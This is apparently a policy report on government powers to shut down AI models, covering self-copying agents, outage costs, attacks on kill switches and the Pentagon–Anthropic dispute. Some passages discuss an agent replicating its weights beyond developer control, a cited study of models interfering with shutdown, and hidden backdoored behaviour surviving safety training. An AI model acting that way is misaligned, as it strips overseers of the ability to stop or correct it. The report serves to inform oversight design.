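Licensed copies are easier to stop, because the developer knows who has them. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the hacking agent's developer had no control over the licensed copy, but the developer's contract named the firm that did. An official with power over that firm could order it to stop running the copy, or go to the data centre if it refused. A developer could prepare by requiring customers to stop within an hour of a request and by using keys that expire.

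A licensed copy of a model may not stay with the customer. In January 2024, a model that closely resembled the French company Mistral's work appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He joked that the person who posted it might consider giving credit, and did not demand its removal. The company would have been more concerned about a more dangerous model, but it would have had no better way to get the weights back.

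### Models hosted abroad

The United States has the most AI computing power to switch off. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American order can also affect part of the remaining 18%, because American cloud companies own many data centres abroad and must obey American law. These companies may face a conflict if the host country forbids the shutdown.

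An order against a Chinese service on Chinese servers would do much less. American officials could penalise resellers and block payments, or have internet providers block the service's addresses. Customers in the United States would lose easy access, but customers elsewhere could keep using the service. Chinese companies also make most of the capable open-weight models, as Hedlin notes, so an American company that lost access to the Chinese service might run the same weights in the United States.

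Export controls could still make a foreign copy harder to run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, but restricting their sale takes months to have an effect. This may slow a foreign host's growth, but it won't stop a model that is already attacking a hospital.

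### A system that copies itself

If an agent has spread to machines that its developer doesn't control, officials' options depend on what it has copied. If the copies are small programs that send each request to a hosted model, the company hosting the model can stop them all at once by refusing those requests. If each copy includes the model's weights, someone has to find and remove every copy.

Now suppose there are 100 complete copies and the number doubles every six hours. There are eight doublings in 48 hours, so the total becomes

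100 × 2⁸ = 25,600.

To keep the number steady, responders have to remove half of all copies every six hours, or about 11% an hour. The table shows the result of removing a fixed share after each doubling.

| Share removed every six hours | Copies after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 25,600 |
| 25% | about 2,560 |
| 40% | about 430 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 60% | about 17 |
| 75% | fewer than 1 |

Because responders have limited staff, they are more likely to be able to remove a fixed number of copies in a given period than a fixed share. Suppose they can remove 1,000 copies every six hours. If they start after 18 hours, they face 800 copies and can remove them all in another 18 hours. If they start six hours later, they face 1,600, and the copies multiply faster than they can remove them. By hour 48 there are 10,600.

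The six-hour doubling time and the assumption that it stays constant are both invented. Doubling in six hours is at least physically possible, because a 1.5-terabyte file takes a little over three hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model small enough for a laptop would take a minute or two.

Finding hardware to run on is a much bigger obstacle. At 19 chips per copy, 25,600 copies of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would need nearly 490,000 H100s. The chips' owners would notice, and the agent would probably run out of suitable machines long before it made that many copies. If it could find room for only 2,000 copies, growth would stop after about 26 hours. A small model could run on many more machines but would be less capable.

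Some evidence supports the assumption that an agent can break into new machines. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as proof that a model can carry out a complete intrusion by itself. But as far as is publicly known, the agents in that attack did not copy their own weights, so the incident provides little evidence about how quickly a model could reproduce.

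The calculation also assumes that responders can find the copies and that a cleaned machine stays clean. Even ordinary malware has been hard to remove. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers more than five years later. Conficker was a simple program that did not adapt to the people removing it, but a capable agent might. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* reports a Berkeley study in which leading models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

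### Whether a shutdown power is still worth having

Some critics conclude that governments are too late. Two weeks after the June order, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer interviewed by TechRound, objects that a kill switch requires a central point of control, which AI doesn't have. The British government made a similar argument when it rejected a kill switch of its own.

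The most capable models still have something close to a kill switch. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, and those models remain ahead of the open ones. A new and dangerous ability is therefore likely to appear first on servers that a few known companies control. An order to the company involved could keep the ability out of most people's hands until an open model catches up.

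Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of how long a shutdown order can hold back a capability. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and the weights of a model with comparable hacking skills became public on 4 November. If the US government had never lifted its order, it would have held back that level of skill for about five months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and five months is enough to repair many software flaws if they use it. The delay is much less useful against a danger that no repair can remove, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

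Critics are right that a shutdown order cannot remove abilities that open models already have. For example, Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws in Amazon's jailbreak report when Anthropic tested it. But critics are wrong about a hosted agent that is attacking somebody, because stopping the agent ends all or most of that attack, whatever models other people have on their computers.

The value of a shutdown power also depends on how long the gap lasts. If open models caught up within two weeks, an order would stop being useful soon after it was issued. AISI's December results suggest that the gap in hacking ability has broadly held since July, even as open models have become much more dangerous.

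## Disruption, accidental activation and attacks on the switch

Stopping a model also stops the useful work it was doing. A justified shutdown can still disrupt hospitals and banks, and an accidental or malicious one would disrupt them for no benefit.

### What customers lost in June 2026

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did little damage to most businesses. GitHub (2026) had offered Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, from the model's release and suspended it three days later, but the other Claude models in Copilot kept working. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most large companies had not yet built anything important on Fable 5. Few law firms had put it into everyday use either, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk*.

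The damage was small mainly because the models were so new. If the shutdown had come a year later, customers might have built far more on them. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes a post by the MP Alistair Carns saying that some British hospitals were already piloting the withdrawn model. Carns did not name the hospitals, and a pilot normally leaves the old way of working in place.

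Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for its return than those who used Anthropic's own platforms. When the new classifier blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, so programmers sometimes got a weaker model than they had chosen.

Security teams complained the most, because they use these models to find software flaws before attackers do. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI, and that the restriction shortened that time (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

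It is unclear how much defenders lost. According to SC Media, Zack Korman, co-founder of a security company, objected that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Organisations with the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover, could presumably keep using it.

A longer or broader shutdown could do much more harm. By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If an order stopped every leading hosted model during a wave of attacks, attackers with open-weight models could keep attacking, and defenders would need open-weight models too, like the one Hugging Face's staff used in July.

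### When several services fail together

Ordinary outages are usually much shorter than the June suspension. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to 3 September 2026, lasting about an hour each and 22.5 hours in total. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, about 20 times that total.

A fault at one developer can spread to products built on its model. On 16 July 2026, a problem at a supplier caused errors in Copilot for four and a half hours, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). On average, 1.4% of requests to Claude Fable 5 failed, with a peak of 31%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model.

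Switching to another model doesn't help if that model is down too. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had trouble on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report that also lists Google's Gemini.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | How long it lasted | Cause the company gave |
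|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | Nearly 3 hours | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok | About 6:45 am | Up to about 3.5 hours | A failure at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 am | 34 minutes, with more errors until 9:55 am | A routing error |

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States and 2,800 from India. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop.

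Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently relied on the same computing centre. AI services that look independent to customers can run in the same building.

Different AI services can also depend on the same network company. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and screens traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent a faulty file to its own servers. Many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or X for about three hours, although nothing was wrong with the models. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

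Shared failures greatly reduce the value of a backup. If two services are each down for 22.5 hours a year at unrelated times, both are down together for only about three and a half minutes a year. On 3 September, Claude and ChatGPT had partial outages that overlapped for at least 34 minutes, roughly the overlap expected over ten years if failures were unrelated. Some customers could still use one or both services.

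Shutting down a popular model could also overload its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had a series of outages in the spring as usage surged. Suppose three suppliers handle 40%, 35% and 25% of all requests, and each can handle 20% more than usual. If the largest stops, the other two can absorb only 12 of its 40 percentage points. The remaining 28 go unserved, or the extra demand brings down the other suppliers too. A hospital that needs a backup may therefore have to pay for reserved capacity.

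### Stopping work halfway through

The number of tasks an abrupt stop leaves unfinished depends on how many tasks agents start per hour and how long each one takes. If a bank's agents make 6,000 transfers an hour, with 30 seconds between debiting one account and crediting the other, a stop interrupts about 50 transfers. If they instead start 200 five-hour jobs an hour, it interrupts about 1,000. Staff have to check each interrupted task before restarting it.

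New work also piles up during a stop. Suppose the bank receives 3,000 suspicious payments an hour, and its staff can check 600 without the agent. After ten hours, 24,000 payments are waiting. When the agent returns, it can check 4,000 an hour, but 3,000 new ones still arrive each hour, so the backlog takes another 24 hours to clear. Meanwhile the bank must either delay honest customers' payments or release some without checking them.

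### One faulty update, 8.5 million computers

The best-known example of one central action stopping computers around the world is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software and frequently sends updates to the computers that run it. That day it sent Windows computers a faulty file, which made the software look for a 21st piece of information when the software had supplied only 20. The attempt crashed the computers.

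CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's customers had 99% of their Windows machines back online after about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurance company Parametrix put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

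A hosted model should recover faster, because the developer can restart its own servers remotely. A stop built into chips could more closely resemble CrowdStrike's failure, particularly if a stopped chip could not receive the command to start again.

CrowdStrike checked its files before sending them out, but the checking program had a bug. The company also sent this type of file to everyone at once. It now releases such files in stages, so a fault should show up on a few machines first.

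A fault in a kill switch can cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to disable a single rule on the company's network. They had never used it on a rule of that type, and doing so triggered a hidden bug. About 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for 25 minutes. An AI developer could similarly take down a whole model while trying to disable one capability.

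Drills can also lead to accidental activation. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. Before running a live drill, a developer should write and test the command that cancels a shutdown.

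Automatic triggers make it harder to catch a false alarm. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown, which would save the time its staff now spend checking an alert but remove their chance to find out before the shutdown that the alert was wrong.

### How an attacker could use the switch

An attacker could harm hospitals and banks by switching off the model they depend on. The attacker would only need a way to issue a command that the developer's servers accept, and would not need to find a flaw in the model.

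On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat and used its management commands to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. Someone with a stolen login for an AI developer's shutdown controls could similarly disable its models.

Thieves often steal less powerful AI credentials. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (*Cybersecurity Monday*, 2026) list recent incidents in which the software companies Railway and OpenCode lost users' API keys. An ordinary key can't stop a model for everyone, but a thief could cut off a hospital's access by using its key to ask for attack code until the developer suspended the account.

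A forged order could work because companies are used to obeying urgent official requests. In 2021, hackers posing as police officers sent Apple and Meta fake emergency requests for users' data, and both companies handed some over. Companies often answer emergency requests without a court order because someone's life may be in danger. A shutdown order with immediate effect, like the one in June, would put an engineer under similar pressure.

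On 2 November 2017, a Twitter customer-support worker deactivated President Trump's account on their last day at the company. Twitter restored it 11 minutes later. The worker's job included the power to deactivate accounts, so they didn't need to hack anything. An AI developer also has to give somebody the power to stop a model, and that insider could misuse it if angry, bribed or threatened.

### Backups and what they cost

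The usual advice is to have a second supplier. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites research by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of large companies used models from at least three families. Using several models doesn't guarantee that a company can move a task between them in an emergency. Forrester warns that models behave differently, so switching can require changes to a product's engineering and design. Gartner, a research firm, calls the ability to switch instantly "expensive but necessary".

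Software for switching between suppliers can become another shared weakness. Nanos and colleagues' list includes an attack on LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many models. A company with two suppliers can lose access to both if it sends all its requests through one such program and that program fails.

A second American supplier would not help if the US government ordered several developers to stop. Forrester advises against simply moving to a European or Chinese model, since that means depending on a different government. An open-weight model on a company's own servers would avoid most of this risk, but the company would have to buy the hardware, keep it secure and accept a weaker model.

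Keeping an earlier model ready is cheaper. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and routine work rarely needs the newest model. Gartner advises companies to choose a replacement for each task according to its risk rather than rely on the supplier's automatic choice. An older model might be good enough to summarise meetings but too inaccurate to check drug doses. The company has to retest the older model whenever the task changes, and an order aimed at a flaw shared by a whole family of models could shut it down too.

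Manual procedures work even when every model is down, as long as enough people still know how to do the job. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, gives the example of accountants who use an agent to take on new clients, who might manage without it for a few days but for whom a stop lasting weeks could be disastrous. At the bank, where staff can check only a fifth of suspicious payments, the procedure also has to set the order in which they check them. Staff need regular practice, which takes time away from the work the agent was supposed to free them to do.

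### Safeguards that slow a real shutdown

The measures that prevent a false shutdown can also delay or weaken a real one.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it hinders a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated orders | Forged letters and calls | Staff must check the order, and a genuine one fails if the official has lost the signing key |
| Two-person approval | One insider, or one stolen login | The second person may be asleep or unreachable |
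| Staged stop | One faulty command stopping everything | Most copies keep running until the later stages |
| Exemptions for hospitals and infrastructure | Loss of essential services | Exempt copies keep running, and attackers have a reason to steal exempt accounts |
| Human check of automatic alarms | A shutdown after a false alarm | An agent has more time to act |

Delays add up when a developer shuts down a model in stages. Suppose the developer stops 1% of copies immediately, then a total of 10%, 50% and 100% at ten-minute intervals. The average copy runs for about 24 minutes after the first command. If one unknown copy is attacking a power grid, it has a 50% chance of running for the full half hour.

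Two-person approval need not cause much delay. If each of two named approvers answers within five minutes 90% of the time, both will do so only 81% of the time. With three people on call, any two of whom can approve, the figure rises to 97%, and a thief still needs two logins. These figures hold only if the people are unavailable at unrelated times, which won't be true if they all rely on the same phone system and it fails.

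Exemptions work best if officials draw them up in advance. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026) describes an exemption that came two weeks after the June order. An earlier list of approved users might have spared these defenders the interruption. But an exemption makes sense only if the danger comes from other users. Hospitals, for example, should be among the first to lose access to a faulty model that is changing drug doses.

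Suppose checking the order takes ten minutes, finding a second approver takes another ten, and the staged stop adds an average of 24. If an agent is doing $1 million of damage an hour, the 44-minute delay allows about $730,000 of damage, which may be worth accepting to avoid a mistaken shutdown of a popular model. At $100 million an hour, the same delay allows about $73 million of damage.

A developer could therefore have a slower procedure for ordinary cases and a faster one for emergencies. An attacker would claim an emergency, as the hackers who fooled Apple and Meta did, so the fast procedure could skip the stages and the exemptions but should still require a valid signature and a second person. Checking a digital signature takes seconds if the government and the developer have already exchanged keys.

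### Contracts, insurance and regulation

Standard contracts offer customers little protection. The NEPIC article quotes Anthropic's terms for Claude, which let the company suspend the service if the law prohibits providing it and exclude liability for the customer's losses, including lost data and profits. Large customers may be able to negotiate compensation, but buyers of a standard product usually can't. Forrester warns that the government could forbid a supplier to give advance notice, even if the contract promises it. A foreign supplier could also shut down a model hosted in Britain by connecting to the data centre remotely.

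Some cyber insurance covers business lost when an IT system fails without an attack. However, policies commonly start paying only after a waiting period of eight to 12 hours, so most AI outages would be too short to qualify. A government-ordered shutdown could outlast the waiting period, but many policies exclude losses caused by government action. A company would also need to check whether its policy covers a failure at a supplier. No general insurance rule requires customers to keep a second model, though an individual insurer could make it a condition of cover.

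Financial regulators go further, with rules that cover technology suppliers in general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to assess their dependence on particular suppliers and to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical function. A hosted model that screens a bank's payments would probably count as such a service. European authorities can supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they published their first list of these suppliers, with 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

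Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to important services within a maximum tolerable level, even in severe but plausible circumstances. American banking regulators advised banks in 2023 to plan for losing a critical supplier, but this guidance is not legally binding.

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to manage risks to the systems they rely on. The NEPIC article argues that the June shutdown made the loss of an AI model a foreseeable risk, so an operator that ignored it could face penalties. This is a law firm's interpretation, and no regulator is publicly known to have penalised anyone on this basis. American hospitals must have a contingency plan for keeping electronic patient records available and secure in an emergency, but that rule does not clearly require them to plan for losing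 an AI model, such as one that drafts discharge letters.

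## Use of shutdown powers for commercial or political ends

People with genuine authority over an AI model can cut off access to it for commercial or political reasons, which is harder to foresee than a bug or a stolen password. A hospital that relies on the model needs a backup in any of these cases. A government can punish a company it dislikes, or a competitor can prompt officials to act against a rival. A state can use other countries' access to a model as leverage, and a supplier can threaten to withdraw a model from a government. There is much stronger evidence that some of these things have happened than others.

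### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of apparent punishment began with a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

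On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that it is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

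Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth ordered the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Agencies started cutting off access the same day. The public could still use Claude, but for many federal employees the effect was the same as a shutdown.

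The label comes from laws meant to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the dispute went to two courts because Hegseth applied the label under two of these laws.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operations. In a later court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

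Anthropic replied that it could not reach Claude on military systems and that a deployed model doesn't change by itself. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In mid-March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

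The remaining concern was that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden fault. Testing might not find one, and Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden harmful behaviour through later safety training. But the same is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

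Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written his memo after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, despite the alleged risk of sabotage.

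The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other label. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This could happen without a remote switch, because a model can refuse a task by itself. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

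The disagreement arises partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law before Lin refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court refers to any person. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's majority held that a supplier's actions can make it a risk, whatever its motive. CCIA warns that the ruling makes ordinary licence terms dangerous for contractors. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

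The courts disagreed about retaliation because the appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon on national security, not because of the wording. The appeals court had already signalled this deference in April, when it refused to suspend the label. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing financial harm to "a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war.

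Both rulings stand for now, so one label is void and the other is in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

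The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, and its worry about refusals in combat was reasonable. But that worry does not explain why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors. Punishment is the most convincing explanation for these broader measures, mainly because the officials gave it as their reason.

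### Was the June order more of the same?

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came while this dispute was still in court, and Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. An official who cared only about those skills would have wanted to look at the other models too.

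However, the evidence of a security motive is better here than in the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, that would be a good reason for urgency, but it was unclear how the government knew. According to Business Recorder, Sacks also said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. Commerce did lift the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon's label has no end date.

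Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before sending the letter. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic says officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that the company argued that other models could do the same thing, but this did not persuade officials.

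The order therefore singled out one company, but the public evidence does not show that officials chose it for political reasons. They may simply have acted on the only report they had received.

### Amazon's part

That report came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers, along with its own competing AI models. A suspension could help Amazon's models but hurt its investment and its cloud sales, so these interests don't show why Amazon reported the flaw.

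It is also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Amazon told Fortune that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says that other technology executives also warned the administration about Fable.

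Amazon's researchers had found a real flaw, though Anthropic considers it minor, and most safety proposals would call for a company to report such a flaw to officials, as Amazon did. The case shows that a company with rival products can supply the evidence for an order without the public learning who requested the order or what was in it. It does not establish that a competitor abused the system.

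American law does little to discourage a company from reporting a rival for selfish reasons. Since a 1961 Supreme Court case about railways lobbying against truckers, courts have generally shielded companies from antitrust liability for petitioning the government, even when they aim to harm a competitor. The main exception is for sham petitions, in which the company uses the process itself, rather than the government's decision, to harm the competitor.

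Medicine regulation offers a better model. Drug companies can petition the Food and Drug Administration with safety concerns about a competitor's cheaper generic drug, and critics long suspected them of using these petitions to delay approval. In 2007 Congress barred the agency from delaying an approval over such a petition unless public health required it. Petitioners must also certify when they learned of the problem and who is paying them. The law professor Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti later found that the agency had rejected 92% of these petitions between 2011 and 2015, so the rule evidently did not stop companies from filing weak ones. But it did reveal petitioners' interests and let approvals proceed while the agency considered the petitions.

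A similar rule for AI would have required Amazon to declare its interests and say whether officials had requested the test. Commerce could also have run the same test on Amazon's models, since a company has less reason to exaggerate a rival's flaw if it expects its own products to face the same test.

### Access as leverage abroad

The June order hurt allies as well as adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted by Business Recorder, complained that it "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from doing research. British MPs objected that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Maldonado concludes that foreign governments now see American AI as something Washington can cut off without warning.

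The order showed that an American official can cut off every foreign user of a model in one evening. The United States did not ask any foreign government for anything in return, but a later administration could make demands under threat of a similar order.

The United States did something similar with satellite images in March 2025, when it wanted a concession from Ukraine, an ally at war. After a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on an American imagery service, hosted on American servers. Officials linked the pause to progress towards peace talks, and lifted it about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

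Sanctions have interrupted software and cloud services more often, and companies have frequently cut off more people than the government was aiming at.

| Case | What the supplier did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, October 2019 | Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in the country to comply with a US order against the government | Adobe obtained a US licence and kept the accounts open |
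| Iran, from July 2019 | GitHub restricted developers' accounts | GitHub obtained a US licence and restored them in January 2021 |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The chief prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions | Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, which decided to move to German software |
| Nayara Energy, India, July 2025 | Microsoft suspended the oil refiner's services after EU sanctions | Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days |

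Anthropic's response in June fits this pattern. Nayara's case also shows that the United States is not the only one with leverage, since an EU decision affected an Indian company through Microsoft, its supplier in Washington State. Nayara was at least able to sue in India, where Microsoft has offices and customers.

Allied governments were already trying to depend less on American technology well before the June 2026 order. Canada committed up to C$2 billion to domestic AI computing in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, and Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned in Davos that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon. These policies show that the concern was widespread, but they were not responses to the order.

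A data centre in Manchester or Montreal full of powerful chips could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic controls the weights and must obey American law. The data centre could have run an open-weight model instead, with somewhat lower quality. The British government's proposed power over risky suppliers would let ministers disconnect a hospital from an American model but not keep it connected.

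An ally's most useful protection might be a prior agreement with the United States. It could exempt named hospitals and public services from an order aimed at someone else, or guarantee them a few weeks to move to another model. The United States might refuse to bind itself in a real emergency, but the exemptions for Mythos 5 show that officials can write such exemptions when they want to.

### When a supplier threatens a government

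There is little sign that Anthropic threatened to use its position against the government, as the Pentagon feared it would. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. Refusing to sell on a customer's terms puts pressure on the customer, but it is very different from threatening to turn off a system already in use.

SpaceX, which now also develops the Grok models, is a clearer example. On 5 June 2025, during an argument on social media, Trump suggested cancelling Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was then the only American vehicle carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, so the personal quarrel put the national space programme in doubt. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and Trump did not act on his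 suggestion.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* and two other outlets reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people would approve of that decision, but a government that depends on a hosted service will still notice that a foreign company judged a military customer's conduct and cut off part of its service.

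The Pentagon's concern is therefore reasonable for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, but much weaker for a copy on the military's own network. A government can reduce the risk by keeping such a copy, writing a long notice period into the contract and having a second supplier ready. These measures all cost money, but officials can take them without declaring a domestic company an adversary.

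### Why a fast power invites selective use

Critics of a shutdown power can use these cases to make a strong argument. An emergency power needs broad triggers because nobody can list every danger in advance, but broad triggers will cover many models at once. Suppose a law permits a shutdown order whenever a model has concealed an action from its monitor, and 20 developers each have such a model. Officials can't investigate all 20 in a week, so they have to choose among them, and the law doesn't determine their choice.

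The official's choice is also hard to challenge. Any company picked will have met the trigger, so a challenger needs evidence that officials picked it for a bad reason. Anthropic was able to convince Lin of retaliation partly because the President and the Defense Secretary had posted their anger online. A judge would have much less evidence against a more discreet official.

A company may lose so much in the first days of a shutdown that it settles before any court hears the case. In June, Anthropic retrained its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to its models. Those may be good policies, but an official could use the same pressure to obtain something improper. The threat of a shutdown can also be enough by itself, and then there is no order to review. Ryoji Morii, a governance consultant interviewed by TechRound, warns that concentrated shutdown power invites political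 and commercial abuse, but adds that a power spread among too many people is useless in an emergency.

Internet shutdowns are the closest precedent for how AI shutdown powers could develop. They work in a similar way. Officials order a few companies to cut off a service at once, usually citing public safety. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests, conflicts or elections. Some governments also use them for minor purposes, such as in Iraq and Syria, which have repeatedly cut off the internet to stop students cheating in exams.

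India, a democracy with independent courts, is the most useful comparison. In August 2019 the government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir when it ended the region's autonomy. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that shutdown orders must be public, proportionate and temporary, but high-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021. A later rule limited each order to 15 days, though officials can issue another when one expires. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee found that the central government kept no records of shutdowns. Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024.

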